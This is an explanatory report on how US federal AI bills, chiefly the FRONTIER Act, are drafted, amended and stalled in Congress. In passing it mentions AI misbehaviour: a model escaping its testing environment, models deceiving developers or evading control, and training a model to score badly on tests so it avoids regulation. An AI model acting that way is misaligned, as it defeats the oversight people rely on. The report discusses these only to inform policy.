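# Writing and advocating for AI legislation and executive orders in Washington, and building coalitions behind them

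## How a federal AI proposal becomes law, and how few do

Federal AI legislation means the bills and statutes Congress uses to set rules for the companies that build AI systems, the people who use them and the agencies that oversee both. The president can also act by executive order, a written directive to federal agencies that rests on powers the president already has. Members of Congress and their aides write the bills, usually with outside help. Advocacy groups, AI companies, academics and executive-branch officials all supply text and push for or against the bills.

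Few federal AI bills become law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists selected AI bills in the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027. On August 3, 2026, it showed that one had been enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours after notice to remove them. None of the listed bills that would regulate developers of the most advanced models had passed either chamber.

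Several people and bodies in turn must support a bill, or at least accept it, and almost any of them can end it. That favors whoever is content with current law, which does not always mean the opponents of regulation. Companies and lawmakers who want Congress to override state AI laws also need a statute, so they face the same obstacles as people who want Congress to regulate AI developers.

### From draft to signature

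In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to put the makers of the most powerful AI models under federal oversight. Anyone may write a bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce one. Members and their aides normally take the policy to legislative counsel, the nonpartisan House and Senate lawyers who turn it into statutory text. Some sponsors then publish a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing the bill. They may also circulate "Dear Colleague" letters to recruit original cosponsors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). To introduce a bill, a House member simply files the text electronically or drops it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor. It is hard for anyone to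 block a bill at this stage, which is one reason there are so many.

The Speaker of the House, on the advice of the chamber's parliamentarian, then sends the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one of them primary. The Senate normally sends a bill to a single committee, the one responsible for its main subject. The committee chair, always a member of the majority party, then decides whether the committee acts on the bill. A bill can advance without a hearing, so *Chapter 11* of a University of Central Florida textbook slightly overstates the point when it equates a chair's decision not to hold a hearing with killing the bill.

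Markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the floor, matters more. The chair picks the text for markup, which can be a new draft instead of the bill a member introduced. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the text to win a majority. A bill therefore usually stalls if the chair has doubts about it.

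Once a committee approves a bill, it goes on a calendar, and many bills on the calendar are never taken up. In the House, the majority leadership chooses which bills reach the floor and under what procedure. Most that do are considered under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For a contested bill, the leadership uses the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, to set the length of debate and the permissible amendments. The bill then needs only a simple majority. The Speaker's opinion therefore matters a great deal. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson called on the AI companies to regulate themselves. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," and reported his view that a moratorium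 on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. While Johnson held that view, a bill to slow AI development had little prospect of a House vote unless 218 members signed a petition to force one.

In the Senate, a much smaller group can block a bill, sometimes even a single senator. The quickest way to pass a bill there is by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. A senator who tells the majority leader in advance that they object has placed a "hold" on the bill.

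The leader can get around a hold, but the process is slow. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, which is a motion to end debate. The Senate votes on it two days of session later, and it usually needs 60 votes. If it passes, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The Senate may have to go through this twice, once to take up the bill and again to finish it. The final vote requires only a simple majority, so the main hurdle for a contested bill is getting 60 votes to end debate. Because of the delay, one objector can hold up a bill that 80 senators support. The Senate met on 176 days in 2024, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), and the leader also has to fit nominations and spending bills into those days.

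Both chambers must then agree to identical text, and many bills pass one chamber but not the other. The 2023 and 2024 figures in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) add up to 660 House bills passed by the House and 178 passed by the Senate. Senate bills did only slightly better, with 275 passed by the Senate and 95 by the House. The DEFIANCE Act, an AI bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026 and, on Steptoe's list, had gone no further by August. Chambers that disagree usually trade amendments until one accepts the other's version. The older method, a conference committee of members from both chambers, has become rare, and the Congressional Record shows no conference reports for 2024.

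The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does nothing, it becomes law, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Biden vetoed 13 measures during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. Sponsors therefore tend to settle the president's objections long before the bill reaches the White House.

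Any bill still pending when a Congress ends dies, according to GovTrack's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*, and its sponsor must introduce a new one. That deadline makes the lame-duck session, between a November election and the seating of the new Congress in January, valuable. It also leads sponsors to try to attach their proposals to must-pass bills, which people expect Congress to enact every year, such as the defense authorization or government funding. A proposal that could never get three days of Senate time on its own may pass as a few pages of a defense bill.

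### Aides and committees

Members decide what to sponsor, but aides do most of the reading, negotiating and drafting. In a member's personal office, the chief of staff manages the operation and weighs political risk, and the legislative director runs the policy agenda. Each legislative assistant under the director covers a set of issues, and the one who covers AI often covers several unrelated subjects too. Legislative correspondents answer constituents' mail. An outside group with a proposal usually meets a legislative assistant well before it meets the member.

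Each committee has two staffs, one answering to the chair and one to the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority party members. These aides tend to know the subject better than aides in members' personal offices. They plan hearings, negotiate amendments and prepare the text for markup, so a sponsor outside the committee depends on them. Aides to the party leaders manage the floor schedule.

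No single committee has jurisdiction over all AI legislation. Senate Commerce has a broad claim because it covers interstate commerce, consumer protection and the government's science and standards agencies. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and commerce generally, while Science, Space, and Technology oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The Judiciary committees of both chambers deal with liability, crime and copyright, so a bill like the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over harm from AI systems, would naturally go to them. The Armed Services committees write the annual defense authorization bill, which gives them a say over AI measures that have little to do with the military.

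One bill can fall into several of these jurisdictions. The FRONTIER Act would create a senior post at the Commerce Department and make willful violations of some orders a crime, which is enough to interest at least three House committees. Each has many other bills to consider. By mid-June 2026, House Energy and Commerce had received 1,477 bills in the 119th Congress and House Judiciary 1,303, according to *US Congress Legislature*, a page from the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

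Some members want to change this arrangement. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, are launching the caucus in that title, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can recruit cosponsors and educate colleagues, but it cannot hold a markup.

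AI bills also share a set of terms. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor lets states impose stricter rules, while a federal ceiling does not. A severability clause determines whether the rest of a law stays in force if a court strikes down part of it. Recent bills define a frontier developer as a company that has trained an AI model using more than a stated amount of computation, and catastrophic risk as the risk that an AI model causes mass casualties or very large property damage. Outside groups often make their case to lawmakers in a sign-on letter, which many groups sign to state their common demands.

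### The odds

Members of the 118th Congress introduced 19,306 measures, according to the two Congressional Record counts. About 2,750 were resolutions of a kind that cannot become law, which the chambers use to express opinions or run their internal affairs. Of the remaining 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, 274 became law, or about one in 60. The National Archives' *118th Congress* list for the first session has 34 public laws, and its list for the second has 240.

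Most failures happen in committee. Over the two years, committees sent bills and joint resolutions to the floor 1,474 times, counting a measure twice if committees in both chambers approved it, so at most about 9 percent of measures got that far. When the Congress ended, 785 measures were still on the two chambers' calendars.

Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) ranked that Congress the least productive since at least the 1980s by number of laws, based on data from the public affairs firm Quorum. It pointed to standoffs between a Republican House and a Democratic Senate and White House, and to infighting among House Republicans. Divided government cannot be the whole explanation. LegiScan counts 10,964 measures introduced and 311 completed in 2009–2010, compared with 19,315 and 275 in 2023–2024. Republicans control both chambers and the White House in the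 119th Congress, yet only 101 of the 16,767 measures introduced by mid-June 2026 had been completed by then. That count will rise, since laws bunch toward the end of a Congress, but it was still far below 275.

One in 60 is a crude guide to any particular AI bill's chances, and in some ways it is too low. Sponsors often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, so when one version passes, the other can look like a failure. Congress also enacts a good deal of policy inside very long bills; The Fulcrum (2025) cites a 1,259-page defense authorization that counts as one law. Steptoe's list still shows the SAFE BOTs Act, on chatbots and minors, as only introduced, but the House passed its contents in June 2026 as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act.

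But some of the 274 successes were very easy to pass. One 2023 law named a veterans' clinic in Indian River, Michigan, another authorized commemorative coins for the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary, and a third let states issue fully electronic duck stamps. No industry lobbied against those bills. A contested, standalone regulatory bill probably has odds well below one in 60.

The denominator also includes bills that their sponsors do not expect to pass. Members introduce some bills to take a position, whether to show voters where they stand, please an ally or shift the range of views under debate. For example, a bill to terminate the Department of Education has had the same number, H.R. 899, in both the 118th and 119th Congresses. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act looks like an AI bill of this kind. It would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress enacts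 a long list of other protections, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in a Congress that their opponents controlled. Such bills can still attract press coverage, draw out other members' views and provide finished text for a friendlier Congress.

Congress may become friendlier to AI regulation in January 2027, when Democrats take the majority in both chambers. NPR reported in September 2026 that party leaders had met the Obernolte–Trahan proposal and a 2024 House task force report on AI "with a shrug", partly because Republicans disagreed among themselves and Democrats preferred to wait for the election. The new majority will replace every committee chair and both chambers' floor leadership, so a bill that only Democrats want will clear those early obstacles more easily. It will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President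 Trump can still veto it.

The table lists the main federal measures on AI risk since 2023, along with some related measures on liability and child safety. "Introduced" means that neither chamber had passed the bill when Steptoe updated its list on August 3, 2026. In December, Newsweek still described AI bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches as waiting in committee.

| Date | Measure | Main effect | Status |
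|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Safety-test reporting by developers of the most powerful models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Nov. 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Risk assessments for high-risk AI systems | Cleared Senate Commerce in July 2024; died with the 118th Congress |
| Apr. 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Statutory footing for the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Cleared Senate Commerce in July 2024; died with the 118th Congress |
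| 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 146) | Removal of nonconsensual sexual images | Became law May 19, 2025 |
| 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws, in the budget bill | Ten-year bar on enforcing many state AI laws | Senate struck it, 99–1, in July 2025 |
| 2025 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460 / S. 1792) | Protection for employees who report AI dangers | Introduced |
| 2025 | RISE Act (S. 2081) | Immunity from civil liability for qualifying developers | Introduced |
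| 2025 | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Federal right to sue over AI harms | Introduced |
| 2025 | GUARD Act (S. 3062; later H.R. 8623) | Age checks and disclosures for chatbots | Introduced |
| Dec. 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws (Trump) | Federal court challenges to state AI laws | President Trump signed it December 11, 2025 |
| 2026 | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (H.R. 9442 / S. 4214) | Halt to building AI data centers | Introduced |
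| 2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Seven-day reporting of dangerous model activity | Introduced |
| 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Required capacity to shut systems down | Introduced |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal oversight of frontier developers | Introduced |
| Jan. 2027 | 120th Congress convenes | Democratic majorities in both chambers | Bills still pending from the 119th Congress die |

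## Turning a policy idea into bill text

Drafting begins with a statement of the problem and the behavior the law should change. "AI companies learn about dangerous incidents and the government does not" is more useful to a drafter than "Advanced AI is dangerous," because it suggests a duty for the companies to report those incidents.

The next step is to write a specification, usually a memo in plain English. For a reporting duty, it should state which companies must report, which events count, who receives the reports, how soon they are due and who can penalize a company that doesn't report. The FRONTIER Act covers these points. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, every frontier developer would have to report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The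 U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could seek up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill is weaker on administrative details, which a specification should also cover. None of its nine sections authorizes funding for the Under Secretary's office. It leaves most of the contents of an incident report to later regulations, and it gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena documents when a report looks incomplete. The sponsors may have omitted these provisions on purpose, since new spending and investigative powers both attract opponents, but without funding or subpoena power the office would struggle to check what companies tell it.

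The choice between "shall" and "may" in a bill determines whether an action is required or optional. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model, but is not required to.

### Amending and borrowing

Once the policy is settled, the drafter looks for existing law to amend or copy. Obernolte and Trahan did both in their June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. One section amends the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. This places CAISI in a law that already has its own definitions, but it makes the section hard to read without the 2020 act open alongside it. The section strikes a word from a heading, changes "term" to "terms", renumbers eight definitions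 and inserts new ones.

Most of the draft's rules for AI companies stand alone, but they use wording from earlier measures. The computing threshold that defines a frontier model, 10^26 operations, also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in a 2024 Senate bill. Terms such as "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework" match those in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Reusing terms leaves less to argue about, and companies that already comply with the California law know roughly what they mean. But a threshold chosen for a 2023 order may be a poor fit for a 2026 bill.

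### Legislative counsel and the first draft

The specification then goes to legislative counsel. Each chamber has its own office, whose lawyers keep requests confidential and work only for members, committees and their aides. A member's office can, however, bring an outside group's experts into the conversation. Counsel often ask about choices that nobody has made yet, such as whether a duty covers a company's foreign subsidiaries. House counsel usually put a section's general rule first, followed by its exceptions, special rules, definitions and effective date, though long bills often put all the definitions at the front.

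The June draft still looks like a working file. Each page shows a file name, "OBERNO_068", and the version's date and time, June 2 at 9:26 a.m. The bill number, official title and committee name are blank.

Publishing a draft in this state lets outsiders catch mistakes while they are easy to fix, and the June draft had some. It moved the 2020 act's definitions to make room for five new ones but inserted only two, which would have left three numbers empty but done no harm. A more serious mistake concerned affiliates, whose revenue counted toward the tests for coverage. The draft defined an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and did not mention direct control. Read literally, it did not treat a company that directly owned an AI developer as that developer's affiliate.

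Sponsors generally collect comments for some weeks, revise the policy, take it back to counsel and introduce the bill. They can most easily use comments that identify a line and propose a replacement. For example, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Counsel could write that into the bill in a sentence or two.

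Revision can also lose supporters. In June 2024, House sponsors of a privacy bill released a new version of their discussion draft. It deleted a section, long praised by civil society groups, that barred discriminatory uses of personal data and required companies to adopt basic AI governance practices, according to IAPP's *One step forward for the American Privacy Rights Act*. A week later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee canceled its markup of the bill. House Republican leaders also disliked the bill, so the deletion was at most part of the reason.

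### Frameworks, model bills and discussion drafts

Some sponsors start with a short framework rather than a draft bill. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a one-page framework that called for licensing advanced AI models, among other things. A framework this short is quick to write and gives opponents little to attack, and two senators from opposite parties can agree on it before they settle the details. But it also postpones the hardest choices, which sponsors may never make.

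In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, complained that the two senators had never published legislation to flesh out their one-page framework. They did not do so until that September, two years after the framework, when they introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI models.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King moved faster. In April 2024 they published a two-page framework on extreme risks from AI, which left open whether an existing department or a new agency should oversee developers. In December, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which assigned that oversight to a new office in the Commerce Department.

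The bill includes many details that a framework leaves out, and somebody could have opposed each of them. It has fifteen definitions, including one for the data centers it covers. The President would appoint the head of the office with the Senate's consent, and the office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Eight named agencies would each have to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Secretary of Commerce would have to recommend any needed changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years.

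The senators kept the framework's narrow focus on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Green-Lowe objected that the bill did nothing about AI systems whose goals conflict with human values. The narrow focus probably made it easier for senators from both parties to agree. But they introduced the bill on December 19, only fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, and Romney was retiring.

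Outside groups can instead write a whole bill. Some AI companies do this, as Anthropic did in 2026. The Center for AI Policy published its model legislation, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. It would mainly require private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it was not satisfied. The text also included emergency powers, security rules for the largest data centers and a reporting duty for wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster could sue.

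A full draft like this shows that the policy can be written as legislation, and it gives aides specific text to argue about. They can also borrow a single section. But no member of Congress has a stake in the draft, and it can become politically outdated. Republicans, who already held the House, took control of the Senate in January 2025. In April, the Center published a rewrite meant to appeal to them, which relied more on private auditors and less on administrative agencies.

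No member introduced the Responsible AI Act as a whole, but Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own bills. Some edits strengthened a safety office's powers, and others protected its officials' financial independence. None of those bills passed. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim because Green-Lowe, citing Washington norms, did not name the offices. Green-Lowe was also writing to raise money for the Center. The claim is still plausible, because an aide who already has a bill can accept a paragraph far more easily than adopt someone else's entire text.

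A discussion draft from members of Congress is as detailed as a model bill and has sponsors from the start. The sponsors can change it without seeming to retreat, because they have presented it as unfinished. But opponents can organize against specific lines before the sponsors have any allies, as happened almost at once with the June draft.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

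The June draft had 269 pages and 46 sections in four titles. The first title regulated frontier developers, and the rest dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. One section concerned liquid cooling for computers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

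Critics focused on the draft's effect on state laws. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also opposed the draft but told the sponsors it was willing to help fix it.

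Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 46 sections, from frontier AI to job training | Nine sections, on frontier AI only | Unclear |
| State laws displaced | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting; no end date in the sponsors' summary | Public Knowledge asked for narrower preemption; the Tech Oversight Project opposed the draft's version |
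| Smallest developers covered | Those above a computing threshold and with over $50 million in revenue | All those above the computing threshold | Unclear |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Unclear; the sponsors credit general feedback for changes to reporting |
| Reportable incidents | Included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | Dropped that item; added a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Unclear; as above |
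| Federal official in charge | Director of CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce, who can write rules | Unclear |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision | Unclear; Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the omission |
| Emergency power | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model, for 45 days at first | Unclear |

The preemption change has the clearest origin. Rep. Lori Trahan credited Public Knowledge's criticism in her office's press release, *ICYMI*, and the group later called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)". A sponsor has an interest in giving this account, but the group did oppose the first version and endorse the second. Public Knowledge was not the only critic of the clause, so its comments alone may not have changed it.

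Several other groups thought the sponsors had listened, and Trahan's office collected their reactions in *What They're Saying*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Trahan's office chose favorable quotations, but several of the people it quoted said the text still had problems.

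An incident that month may also have influenced the bill. An OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the new cosponsors, cited the escape in the release from Trahan's office announcing the bill. Her remark shows that the sponsors used the incident to argue for the bill, but not that it led to the shorter reporting deadline or the power to shut down models. Both provisions would be natural responses to such an incident, but the sponsors had been revising the text for weeks by then.

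The removal of the whistleblower section is harder to explain. The June version protected employees across the AI industry and did not let them waive those protections. The July bill would let members of the public, including employees, report incidents confidentially, but it would not stop employers from firing employees who did so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* made the omission one of its two main complaints, along with preemption. The sponsors gave no reason in their summary, but they may have preferred to leave the subject to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill that was already pending.

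Requests kept coming after the bill's introduction. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, sought to add language on containing AI models and to have the bill marked up in September, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups sent the Senate their minimum terms for any federal law. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. The July bill only partly met this demand, because large developers would write their own safety frameworks, though these would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary.

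### Two summaries in November

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, and the full text was to follow, according to Targeted News Service. That reversed the usual order. In June the sponsors had published the draft itself along with the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Groups can learn from a summary whether a sponsor has taken up their main requests, but they need the full text to judge whether the wording will work when courts apply it.

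The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a different bill, the SAFE AI Act. They presented it as a broad measure in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and asked for comments before publishing full text. Readers could compare Trahan's summary with the July bill, but they had no earlier text to compare with the SAFE AI Act outline.

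An outline is a good way to get advice on large questions, such as whether a bill should require licenses or only audits. A heading is easier to change than a finished section, which may need new definitions, penalties and cross-references. Potential cosponsors may also feel more ownership of a bill they joined before anyone wrote it. But people can agree on an outline and then discover that they meant different things. An outline would not have revealed the June draft's problem with affiliates, which lay in three words of a definition. Sponsors who begin with an outline therefore still need a second round of comments on the text.

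An outline was more attractive than usual because a bill introduced in late November 2026 would have only about six weeks to pass before the 119th Congress ended. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would lose little if they spent those weeks collecting comments and introduced a better text in the new Congress.

### A broad package or a narrow bill

Between June and July, Obernolte and Trahan also changed their approach to winning votes. The June draft was a broad package, which wins votes for its main provision by including others that different members want. One member who cares little about frontier AI might vote for it because it funds AI programs at community colleges, and another because it renews a 2015 cybersecurity law.

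Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took the same approach with another discussion draft. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* described a bill that is built around "4 Cs", including children and creators, and would write President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws into statute. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* lists "Frontier AI Model" and "Superfund Site" (a place with hazardous waste) among the bill's defined terms.

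Each addition to a broad package can bring opponents as well as supporters, and it can send the bill to another committee. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees (Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology), according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The June draft, with its provisions on schools, job training and financial crime, would probably have gone to several more, and each could have delayed it. A long bill is also harder to endorse, because an advocacy group with four employees can read nine sections closely but will struggle with 269 pages.

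The sponsors may have given up less than it seems by narrowing the bill. They kept the rules for frontier models, which were the part of the draft that mattered most to many AI companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) described the new bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, so the workforce and research titles could still advance as separate bills. A short bill is also easier to attach to must-pass legislation.

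But a narrow bill leaves its sponsors with little to trade. Members who wanted the community college money have no particular reason to vote for the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' main remaining offer is to the AI companies, which would accept federal oversight in exchange for freedom from some state rules. Many of the bill's natural supporters dislike that trade. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, which the FRONTIER Act would prevent on the subjects it covers.

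## Deciding whom the bill covers and what it requires

Anyone drafting an AI-risk bill has to decide which models and companies it covers, which harms it addresses, what the companies must do and who enforces it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of state and foreign rules, notes that governments still disagree on key definitions and that such disagreements have often held up bills. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, covers most of these points in detail, but several of its provisions have defects that the sponsors could fix in a few words.

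### Which models count

The FRONTIER Act first defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The 2024 Romney bill, S. 5616, would have covered data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second. A data center at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

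The count includes later training, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning exceeds the 10^26 threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The text is less clear about a company or university lab that downloads someone else's openly released frontier model and adjusts it slightly. The model's total is still above 10^26, but a "frontier developer" is an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and a small adjustment may or may not count as training it.

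Computation is only a proxy for danger, and critics think it is a poor one. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that better algorithms could let a developer match today's best models with less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. That is half the threshold, so a company that trained only models of that size would have no obligations under the bill.

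The official in charge, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could not respond by lowering the threshold. Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary to "increase" it and does not mention reducing it. Yet the same section requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it will capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are mostly a reason to lower it. The restriction looks deliberate, since the review due every two years covers only whether to raise the thresholds. Smaller companies know that no future official can extend the law to them, but if the threshold turns out to be too high, Congress will have to pass another law.

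King would let the Under Secretary move the number in either direction. King would also cover any model that scored high enough on tests chosen by the Commerce Department. Test scores are closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer cannot know them until it has trained the model, and it could avoid coverage by training the model to do badly on the tests.

Defenders of thresholds concede that they are imperfect. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, called them "a useful and necessary tool" in comments on a California report about frontier models. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the developer's chips and electricity use. The threshold also determines only who gets a closer look, so it doesn't have to measure danger precisely. These are good reasons to use computation, but they do little to justify a threshold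 that can only go up.

A single compute threshold also works poorly for some models. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent, and it covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a specialized biology model, however large.

### Which developers count

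The bill defines every company that has trained a frontier model as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and then sorts these companies by size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

A "large" frontier developer has had both more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has had both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. These totals include affiliates' revenue and spending and are recalculated on the first day of every month.

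The table applies these tests to four invented companies that have each trained a frontier model. The last column shows the result if passing either test were enough.

| Developer | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier under the bill | Tier if either test were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a research lab with no products | $0 | $3 billion | Lowest | Large |
| Birch, a chatbot start-up | $400 million | $2 billion | Large | Large |
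| Cedar, a fast-growing lab | $4 billion | $15 billion | Large | Very large |
| Dogwood, a technology conglomerate | $300 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Very large |

Alder has spent three times the amount required for the large tier, but it has sold nothing, so it stays in the lowest tier. It does not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or register. If it began selling $5 million of services a month, it would pass $50 million during the eleventh month and would then have 90 days to publish a framework. Until then it could train models as powerful as Dogwood's with far less oversight.

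King found the same gap in the top tier, since a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. King proposed placing a company in that tier if it met either the revenue test or the spending test. That would move Cedar up, but it would also include a retailer with $100 billion in sales that spent $300 million training a single model. A spending test alone would work better because it would move Alder and Cedar up and leave the retailer in the lowest tier. The revenue test presumably exists to protect start-ups, but a start-up that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

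Whether a bill covers a company can then depend on what counts as spending. The FRONTIER Act counts money "paid or incurred" for AI development, regardless of how the company accounts for it. Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote a draft statute that instead counts expenditures recognized under standard accounting rules and mostly attributable to frontier AI research. A company that buys $1.5 billion of chips for training and spreads the cost over five years would record an expense of $300 million a year, or $900 million over 36 months. If Ball's wording refers to that expense, the purchase alone would not meet a $1 billion threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act it would do so immediately. The FRONTIER Act's definition is harder to avoid through accounting choices, but Ball's relies on figures that auditors already check.

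The definition of an affiliate still omits direct control, as the June draft's did. If Dogwood owned Alder through a holding company, Alder would count Dogwood's money and become a very large developer, but on a literal reading it would stay in the lowest tier if Dogwood owned it directly. A judge might not read the law so literally, but the sponsors can avoid that risk. Ball's draft covers anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls a company and treats 25 percent of the votes as control.

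### Which harms count

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, in one of three ways. The model could help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. It could act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. Falling share prices do not count as property damage.

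The single-incident rule matters most for harm that accumulates. If a model acting alone commits 3,000 frauds of $400,000 each, the losses total $1.2 billion, but the text does not specify whether the frauds count as one incident or 3,000.

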